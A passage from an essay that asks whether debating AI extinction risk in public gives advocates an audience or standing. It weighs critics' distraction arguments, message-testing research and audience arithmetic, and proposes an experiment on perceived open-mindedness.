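Bender and Hanna have some evidence about that. They recall that Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, devoted one of his nine AI forums entirely to existential risk, with Stuart Russell and someone from MIRI among the guests. Whether one in nine is too many depends on how likely one thinks extinction is. The example of Sanders supports them better, because he had a long record of working on labor and chose to spend this event on extinction. But Maréchal said that a few weeks before the panel she had attended his press conference on AI with leaders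 of the nurses', teachers', flight attendants' and auto workers' unions, and found it impressive. Evidently he had not dropped labor to take up extinction.

Some critics think frightening talk of powerful machines does harm by making AI companies look like good investments. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into premises and doubts that the talk caused the investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted investors, and the rush to build more powerful systems then frightened people. The paper grants that technology executives could distract people from current harms when they resist regulation and promise to police themselves. But that would be a reason to distrust executives, and most advocates who debate in public don't run AI companies.

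Distraction is probably less of a danger in a debate than in the news stories used in the experiments. Readers of those stories saw nothing about present harms, while the Toronto audience heard Mitchell raise them in both her opening and closing statements.

### Is extinction even a good message?

Some campaigners have come to doubt that an audience for the extinction thesis is politically useful, though critics of platforming tend to assume it is. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that years of warnings about extinction had not produced a lasting public movement. They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental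 health.

The lead author works for a foundation that campaigns on AI, so the researchers had good reason to find out which messages work, since they would be using them. If they are right, advocates who care mainly about publicity should stop debating extinction and discuss the issues Bender wants them to discuss. Their result doesn't conflict with what Hoes and Gilardi found, because someone's survey answer can shift by a quarter of a point without that person joining a protest.

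But the test dates from November 2025, ten months before Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Shor reported that AI's importance to voters had jumped. A message that doesn't move people in a quiet year may have a very different effect just after an insider has resigned over the same concern.

### What people would have heard anyway

Hinton, Bengio and the leaders of the main AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction about three weeks before the Munk debate, with no skeptic alongside them. The debate can't have done much for the extinction thesis that the statement hadn't already done, but it did add two skeptics, LeCun and Mitchell.

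By 2026 both camps could reach large audiences without meeting an opponent. Tegmark had a senator's panel and Yudkowsky had a bestseller. Sankar told television viewers that AI safety was a doomsday cult, Pinker made his case on a sympathetic podcast, and Bender and Hanna had their own show and a book. Maréchal complained that effective altruists were also gaining influence by putting money into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. If she is right, keeping advocates off debate stages would leave much of their influence untouched.

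The realistic alternative to most debates is therefore an interview in which nobody disagrees. Judging by the vaccine experiments, a debate should persuade a smaller share of its listeners than an interview would, but it may draw more listeners. Suppose, with invented rates, that an advocate convinces 10 of every 100 listeners when speaking alone and 4 when facing a good opponent. The debate then convinces fewer people only if its audience is less than two and a half times as large. An interview with 5,000 viewers would convince 500 people, and a debate with 15,000 would convince 600. Those are roughly the audiences for an ordinary episode of *Doom Debates* and for the $10,000 debate with Yudkowsky, so an opponent can increase the audience by that much, even one who hardly argues about extinction.

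This gives critics a more precise version of their charge. The charge is weakest when a prominent skeptic debates an advocate who is already famous, since the skeptic mainly supplies the missing reply. It is much stronger when the skeptic brings the audience, as Hotz may have done. A skeptic with a large following who appears on an advocates' small channel gives it an audience it couldn't have reached alone. The commenter who wanted debates to "normalise" AI risk was hoping for that.

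The standing an advocate gains from a debate is harder to measure than the size of the audience. Bengio already had standing from decades of research, and part of Bender and Hanna's complaint is that scientists like him and Hinton lend the thesis their credibility. An advocate without a doctorate or a famous discovery gains more from sharing a stage with someone who has both, though none of the experiments measured that gain.

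### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have measured whether watching advocates debate makes people think they are less closed-minded, the effect that would matter most to advocates accused of being a cult. The vaccine researchers asked people about vaccines, Koehler asked what experts think, and Hoes and Gilardi asked about risks.

The experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch an advocate alone, the same advocate debating a skeptic, or a version of the debate edited to include the advocate conceding a point. They would then ask participants how likely extinction is, what most experts believe, and whether advocates like this one would change their minds if they were wrong. Detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups four times out of five takes about 16/*d*² people per group. For a small effect of a tenth of a standard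 deviation, that means 1,600 per group and 4,800 in all, the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

Viewers' opinions of the advocates and of the extinction thesis might not change together. Viewers could decide that an advocate is admirably open to argument but wrong about AI. They could also find the case for extinction more convincing after hearing a weak reply to it, and still think that the people who make it belong to a cult.
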